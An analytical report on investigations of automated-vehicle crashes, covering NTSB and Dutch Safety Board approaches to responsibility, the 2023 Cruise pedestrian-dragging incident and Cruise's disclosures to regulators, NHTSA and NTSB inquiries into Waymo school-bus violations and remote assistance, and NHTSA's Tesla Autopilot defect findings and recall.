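The Board responds to such criticism by saying that it does not assign blame. It identifies a probable cause to help prevent future crashes, and its priorities appear in its recommendations.

If responsibility means being asked to change something, the Board gives nearly all of it to organisations. After the eight crashes, it addressed no recommendations to individual drivers. It addressed them to governments, manufacturers, standards bodies and associations, and in one case to Apple, which employed the Mountain View driver.

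The weakness of this approach is that far more people see the causal statement than the recommendations. The trucking magazine Land Line covered the shuttle report under the headline *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash*. The technology site The Next Web headlined its 2017 article on the Williston statement *US authorities conclude last year’s fatal Tesla crash was mostly human error*, though the Board had never said what share of the cause was human error. The article also reported that the car had played a "major role", so its headline put more blame on the people than its text did.

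The reply also depends on somebody acting on the recommendations, which are not binding. When a company ignores those addressed to it, the public sees only a statement about an inattentive driver. The Board could keep its method and reduce this problem by opening each statement with the danger and the missing safeguards, and listing the driver's inattention alongside them. Its rules allow a statement to begin with the machine, as the one on the Mountain View crash did.

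### A Dutch report without probable causes

Nine days after the NTSB adopted its Tempe report, the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) published *Wie stuurt?* ("Who is in control?", 2019), which did not rank causes. The report used six crashes as illustrations and examined how drivers, the car industry and the government were managing the risks of driver assistance. The Board also does not address guilt or liability. It set out the standards it expected of everyone involved, such as showing that a new technology makes roads safer, and then looked for where they fell short.

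The most telling crash happened on 30 January 2019, on a provincial road in North Brabant. A Tesla driver believed he had switched on Autopilot, but only cruise control was active. To turn on the steering as well, he had to pull a lever towards him twice. He had instead pushed it up twice, which set the speed and then raised it. When he looked at the central screen, the car drifted into the other lane and hit an oncoming Nissan, killing the Nissan's driver.

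The driver had some clues that Autosteer was off. A steering-wheel symbol stayed grey instead of turning blue, and he would not have heard the sound that confirms activation. In an American report, the probable cause might well have begun with his distraction. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid recorded both his mistake and his distraction, but concluded that the design was not foolproof enough, because a slip with a lever could lead to a serious accident. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the NTSB's Mountain View findings, takes a similar view and calls for minimum requirements on how such cars interact with their drivers.

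In another case, a Tesla on Autopilot drove straight over the middle of a roundabout at about 84 km/h, seriously injuring its driver. The manual said Autosteer was for motorways. But it also explained how the system limited speed in built-up areas, which implied that drivers could use it there, and it gave no warning about roundabouts.

The Dutch inquiry treated inattention as a predictable result of the driver's new job. It argued that someone who supervises automation is an "operator" and may take more than six seconds to react instead of about two. Manufacturers knew this, but some called inattentiveness misuse, and they relied on disclaimers and the driver's legal liability. In *Who is in control?*, a presentation of the report, Berends (2020) said that the driver was legally responsible but "not the central point of focus" in how industry and government handled the technology.

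This comes close to what Elish and Leveson ask for, but the approach has drawbacks. The Onderzoeksraad acknowledged that its six crashes, most of them involving Teslas, were not a representative sample. It also reconstructed them in less detail than the NTSB did the Tempe crash, so its claims about the industry rest heavily on interviews and earlier research. It still judged drivers by what an attentive person would have done. In a motorway pile-up near Leiden, it found that the Tesla driver had reacted quickly enough to the car directly ahead, but said that he should have been looking further up the road.

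Four of its six recommendations went to the Dutch transport minister, one to carmakers and their associations, and one to trade bodies for dealers and importers. On the day of publication, the minister accepted all four in a letter to parliament, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2019). One of the four was to press the European Commission to make manufacturers prove that new driver assistance improves safety.

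*Strengthening the Regulatory Framework for ADAS to Improve Road Safety*, a joint letter from the ETSC and the Dutch Safety Board to the European Commission in April 2022, called manufacturers "primarily responsible for the safe design of a new technology". It noted that two international carmakers' associations had expressed willingness to improve road safety but had not described any plans in detail.

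## A company-commissioned inquiry: the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her about 20 feet. The NTSB's April 2026 list of automated driving investigations does not include the crash, and the fullest public account comes from two firms that Cruise hired. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and the press. Cruise filed both reports with a California regulator in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's redacted (Cruise, 2024).

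### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light changed. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where she seemed to be signalling to oncoming traffic. Exponent used the Cruise car's video and sensor data to reconstruct what happened next. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

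| Time in seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan, which has carried her on its hood and roof | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet short of where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software starts sending braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
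| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police called that driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation.

The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, it was predicting paths for them that could cross. But the software checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent named this omission as a contributing factor.

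In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. He thinks this may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. That is debatable, because the prediction was correct and the law allows drivers to take precautions other than slowing down. The safety case is stronger, since a slower car would have had more time to respond to whatever happened next.

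Cruise's announcement of the findings said that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent was more cautious, writing that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Exponent's own stopping calculation indicates that the car could have avoided her altogether if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, and somewhat more once the brakes' delay is included. An ordinary car can brake that hard. Software that reacted to the first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to trigger the brakes.

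Exponent assumed that a human driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. This sum is slightly too pessimistic, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. The NTSB's estimate for Tempe has the same problem. With 2.1 seconds to respond, the quickest drivers in Exponent's range might just have stopped in time. Most would not have, so the conclusion about human drivers is better supported than the one about the software.

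### Why the car moved again

After the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software began to lose track of her. It classified her correctly for the last time 0.3 seconds before the second impact. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without identifying what it was.

Contact with the car's exterior then triggered a separate collision detection system, which used the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body blocked the lidars' view of most of her. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system recorded a side impact.

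If the software had detected a frontal collision with a person, it would have ordered an emergency stop and kept the car there. Instead it classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and ordered an "outermost lane stop", a pullover to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on. Exponent called the misclassification the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor. If either the classification or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

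The missing "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage, because the software treated a collision with any non-vehicle as a collision with a person. The harm came from a wrong position, unlike in Tempe, where a changed label erased the pedestrian's tracking history.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body held it back, making one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, which the software registered as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, the car could have kept moving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

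Exponent said plainly that an alert and attentive driver would have known at this point that they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This compares the robotaxi with a careful driver, and the Nissan's driver was not careful.

Pulling over is meant to bring a car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It clears the road after a scrape with another vehicle, but after a collision with a person it means moving when the sensors may be unable to detect that person. Christopher Hart had worried that a Tesla stopping in a fast lane might cause further collisions, but this crash happened on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where waiting would have done little harm.

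Remote assistance staff in Arizona could have told the car to stay still, but it did not wait for them. They connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a driverless car should wait for such advice after any detected collision. He speculates that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that does not wait.

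In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise said an update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The defect it described concerned only a car's behavior after a collision and did not include the failure to anticipate the initial collision.

### What Cruise told officials

Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging that night. One at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. According to notes from an internal interview, a remote assistance operator had seen the car already pulling over. Cruise's managers did not learn this from them. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues in an online "war room".

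More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging by the morning, before the first meeting with officials. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. Cruise staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and kept showing them a video that left out the dragging.

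Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise intended to take a different approach with officials. The company planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video the same afternoon, but no written mention until November |
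| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise says it played the full video, with glitches; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly, officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | None needed |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | A phone call that left out the dragging | Full video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |

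The meeting with city officials is good evidence that viewers could see the dragging when the video played. That makes Cruise's silence in the other meetings harder to excuse, since its staff knew about the connection problems. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting recorded the deputy general counsel's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The deputy general counsel later approved a written report to NHTSA that left out that movement.

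Quinn Emanuel could not establish what the DMV saw. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV that the full video had not been shown. The law firm thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video or tried to.

Accounts of the phone call also conflict. In a sworn declaration filed by the CPUC (2023), an analyst said Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he did not offer her any video. The representative said he had offered it and she had declined. Quinn Emanuel found some support for his account in internal messages, but these came from Cruise, and the firm did not interview the analyst.

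### How Quinn Emanuel divided responsibility

The law firm put most of the responsibility on Cruise's leaders. It found that the response had "no captain", that more than 200 people had passed through the war room, and that the chief executive, operating officer and legal officer were disengaged from dealing with regulators. The leaders had been preoccupied with correcting early news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. That effort drew attention away from the fact that the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian.

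The report also blamed the company's culture, describing an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, argued that the conduct it condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise probably behaved more openly than most large ones. If he is right, replacing Cruise's executives would not have dealt with the wider problem.

Quinn Emanuel was more lenient towards junior staff. A paralegal had drafted the first two written reports to NHTSA, neither of which mentioned the dragging. He said he had not known about it when he filed the first. The firm faulted the lawyers who gave him so much authority with so little supervision. It also said the engineer who played the video should not have been responsible for explaining the crash to regulators.

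On the most serious question, the inquiry concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video that same day and shown it to the city, which would make little sense if it had planned to hide the dragging. But the inquiry also had second-hand accounts of employees being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Their relief doesn't prove that anyone had planned to hide it, but it does suggest that some people understood what the DMV had missed and chose not to point it out.

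Cruise's decision to keep its driverless cars on the road received less attention than the disclosures. On 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept operating for another three weeks.

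### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere within days. Fines followed over the next year.

| Authority | Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account of the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that left out the dragging |
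| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record submitted to NHTSA |

All three fines were for what Cruise had reported. Only the DMV's suspension was also based on how dangerously the car had behaved.

Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and the final fine of $112,500 was the most state law allowed, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also put Cruise under two years of supervision, with regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. A review of Cruise's past crash reports had found four more that needed extra detail.

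The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise met its conditions. In return, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Cruise's own lawyers had found that intent to mislead was not established. The admission makes it hard to treat that finding as final, though the two conclusions do not flatly contradict each other, because the charge is worded more broadly and companies may admit to things in a settlement to avoid a trial.

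Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). That is nearly four times the three fines combined.

The loss of its permits and of public trust harmed the company far more. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt had resigned and that Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The driverless service had not restarted by then.

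### What an inquiry paid for by the company can show

Quinn Emanuel's timeline of who knew about the dragging deserves considerable trust. It is detailed and mostly based on records made at the time. Cruise gave the firm access that few outsiders would get, and the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It also published private messages that embarrassed Cruise, its client.

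The inquiry's conclusions about what happened in meetings are weaker because the investigators interviewed no regulators and so heard only one side. Several contractors who had been at the scene or on remote assistance duty also declined or did not respond, in some cases after Cruise had laid them off.

Koopman recommends assuming that both reports are as favourable as possible to a company trying to regain trust. That seems too harsh on Quinn Emanuel's account of the disclosures, but Cruise did have something to gain. Many of the leaders the report criticised had left by the time it came out, so the new management had little to lose by accepting its findings. Prosecutors also counted the internal investigation and its publication in Cruise's favour when they agreed to the settlement.

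The questions chosen for the two reports may have protected Cruise more than the answers did. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars to engineers. Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise, excluded the company's safety systems and culture from its review. Neither report examined how Cruise managed the risks of its technology, the area where the NTSB had found most of Uber's failings in Tempe.

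The two reports explain why the software made the car pull over, but not why Cruise had decided to let a car move by itself after hitting a person. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents justifying where its cars could pull over, but the published version of its report redacts the details. SFist reported that California regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

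## Open federal investigations of Waymo cars: school buses and a child in Santa Monica

The NTSB is investigating two January 2026 incidents involving driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. In Santa Monica, California, another hit a nine-year-old girl, who reported minor injuries. The Board released preliminary reports on both in March 2026. It has not issued a probable cause for either, and its account of the facts may still change.

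### A cautious car and a wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

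The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

In Austin, the software had stopped the car correctly and a person's answer set it moving again, whereas in Tempe, Uber had relied on a person to catch what its software missed.

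The agent's "No" is hard to explain, because the morning was clear and bright. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the car perceives. The NTSB has not said which of these the agent used, or for how long. Three of the other vehicles passed in the lane next to the bus, on the Waymo car's side. One of them may have briefly hidden the stop arms, and the passing traffic may have made the bus look as if it was not loading, but these are only guesses. A slow connection is less likely, because Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and stop arms stay out much longer than that.

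The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean either that it was another vehicle or that the signals were off. It also asked the agent to label a scene without mentioning that the car might drive on as a result. A safer version would ask only whether the stop arms were out, and the car would wait if the agent could not tell.

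Another question is whether the software should have accepted the agent's answer. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars can reject an agent's advice and refuse unsafe paths. It gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. That check works when the sensors can detect the danger. A car passing a school bus may have a clear lane ahead and still be at risk of hitting a child who steps out.

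The NTSB has not reported what probability the software had already assigned to the signals being active, which affects how much weight the agent's answer deserved. As an invented example, suppose that probability was 90 per cent and that agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16 per cent. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent. One answer from a reliable person may therefore not be enough when a mistake could kill a child and waiting does very little harm.

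Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Cruise's design, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, whatever the company calls it. The Austin incident supports him, since the agent's one-word answer determined how the car should classify the bus. He also suggests that a Waymo car may drop to Level 2 while it waits for advice. This is less convincing, because the agent's job did not include watching the road continuously or braking.

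### What seven companies told a senator

Markey's questions were part of an inquiry by his own office, not a Senate committee. In February 2026, he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how often the staff get an answer wrong.

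The published replies, which begin with Aurora's in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), include a ten-page letter from Waymo. Waymo declined to describe any incident involving remote assistance, saying this was confidential business information. It did describe how it manages its agents, who train on recordings of real events, must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, so they have some reason to answer quickly.

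Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). One agent can cover about 43 cars only because agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an agent usually responds within seconds, and the agent then moves on to another car's request. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

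About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. The agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. Markey called this an unprecedented safety risk. The concern is reasonable because traffic rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains these agents in local US rules. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

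Markey's report also criticised differences between companies in the signal delay between cars and remote staff. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Delay matters more for Tesla because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

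The report says every company promised that its cars would ignore dangerous guidance from remote staff, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo wrote more cautiously that its system "can" reject suggestions, but the check it presents as a safeguard did not stop the car in Austin. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and his office said he would introduce a bill setting standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, and for delay and reporting.

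### School bus violations before and after a software fix

The January incident was one of a series. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation after a media report and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

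School buses in Austin have cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and had asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, according to an email from Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district's count had reached at least 24 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation, according to Particle.news' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Waymo After Robotaxis Passed Stopped School Buses*. Waymo refused to suspend service during school travel times.

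Waymo traced the fault to how its software predicted and planned, after the cars had already detected the buses. Its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. Software that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
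3. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could then wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus.
4. It drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 recalled vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The cars kept running after the recall, though Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) mistakenly reports that it took them off the road.

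The car in the January incident had this fix, but its mistake seems to have had a different cause. It drove on after a person told it that the bus had no active signals, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was trying to get out of the bus's way. The fix could therefore have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this mistake. Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

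On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation after nearly 13 months and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. The new inquiry will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, but it has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

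That finding is strong evidence that the problem continued, but the fix may still have made violations less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the fix and the recall query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, there would have been about as many violations after the fix as before it even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by three-quarters. The fleet may also have encountered more buses as Waymo expanded.

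Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

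Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Education Week (2026). People do often pass stopped school buses illegally, about 39.3 million times in a year according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The comparison depends on how often each group encounters a stopped bus, and Waymo has said only that its cars do so thousands of times a week. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car, which would help settle the question.

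Koopman's other criticism is easier to accept. He argues that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or kept the cars away from school buses until it had shown the problem was solved. Either would have cost the company money and inconvenienced passengers, but only for a few hours on school days. He adds that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

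### A child between stopped cars

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, then turned left and drove north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car. She ran across the road, passing between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

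The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit the child near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need to go to hospital.

The Suburban, a large SUV, probably hid the child until she was almost in the Waymo's lane. She came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her, so the car might have missed her if it had arrived a few tenths of a second later.

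Waymo has said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at a higher speed. This is plausible for a driver who approached at the same speed, because software can react faster than a person. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly. The table below gives stopping distances, assuming that an alert person starts braking after one second, software starts after 0.3 seconds, and both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared.

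| Who is driving | Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17 mph | 11.7 metres |
| Person | 10 mph | 5.9 metres |
| Software | 17 mph | 6.4 metres |
| Software | 10 mph | 2.8 metres |

On these assumptions, a human driver approaching at 10 mph needs slightly less room to stop than a car driven by software approaching at 17 mph, so a modest difference in speed can cancel out the advantage of the software's faster reactions.

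NHTSA is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In either case, a driver would have reason to expect a child between the vehicles.

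The car hit the girl where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It could have sped up gently from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so its speed does not prove that it broke the lower limit. Staying within the limit would not show that the car was going slowly enough, however. Many drivers would have gone at least as fast, but Waymo could choose to have its cars pass a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at 10 mph, which would add only seconds to a trip.

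NHTSA is also looking at what the car did after the impact. It stayed in its lane while a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services, and later followed the agent's directions to move to the kerb. This was much safer than the response of the Cruise car in San Francisco, which pulled over with a woman underneath it. But Waymo's letter to Markey describes a design closer to Cruise's, in which a car that detects a collision pulls over whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. The NTSB has not explained why the car in Santa Monica stayed in its lane.

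## Regulators' defect investigations and crash counts

The NTSB explains individual crashes, while NHTSA's defect investigators look for faults that recur across many. NHTSA can treat a design as defective if it makes driver inattention likely and the car does little to counter that inattention, even when drivers ignored the manufacturer's instructions.

### From 956 crashes to a design fault

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, and that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash on average.

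The agency then widened its search. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They examined 446 in detail, using video, data logs and event data recorders. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some. They sorted the crashes like this:

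| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
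| An early version of Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

Only the first three groups, 467 crashes in all, counted towards the finding. This excluded 16 of the 29 fatal crashes, so a count of deaths "involving Autopilot" would have been a poor measure of how many the design helped cause.

Investigators then asked whether an attentive driver could have responded. In 109 of the frontal crashes, they could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was in view for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

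These percentages cover only drivers who crashed, not those who looked up and braked in time, so they do not describe Autopilot drivers in general. They also do not alone show that Tesla was responsible, since drivers can be inattentive in any car. NHTSA connected the crashes to Tesla with three further findings. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for engagement, so a driver could pass the car's checks without watching the road. The pattern appeared in every model and hardware version, which made a faulty part an unlikely explanation. Other manufacturers had made different choices, which showed that alternatives were feasible.

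One of those choices was to make Autopilot resist the driver's hands and switch Autosteer off if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. In the other Level 2 cars NHTSA tested, the system paused when the driver adjusted the steering, then resumed by itself. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The design could also leave a car holding its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 crashes of this kind in the detailed review, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. The driver in the Dutch crash in North Brabant made a similar mistake about which functions were on.

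NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It attributes the gap to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the confidence it invited by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", as Christopher Hart of the NTSB had done seven years earlier.

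The evidence for this is good in the frontal crashes and less direct in the others. A driver whose car slides on a wet road may have been paying full attention and still been unable to recover. NHTSA counted those crashes because Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions but did not prevent it. The mix of crashes also depended heavily on how NHTSA learned of them. Frontal collisions made up 57 per cent of the relevant crashes in the detailed review and 31 per cent in the later one, so neither figure reliably shows how Autopilot usually fails.

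### The Autopilot recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot. It stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a software update that would improve warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. NHTSA also used the word "misuse", but called it foreseeable. That shifts much of the responsibility to Tesla, because a manufacturer is expected to design for mistakes it can foresee.

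By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a workshop visit seldom reach that rate. But the rate doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

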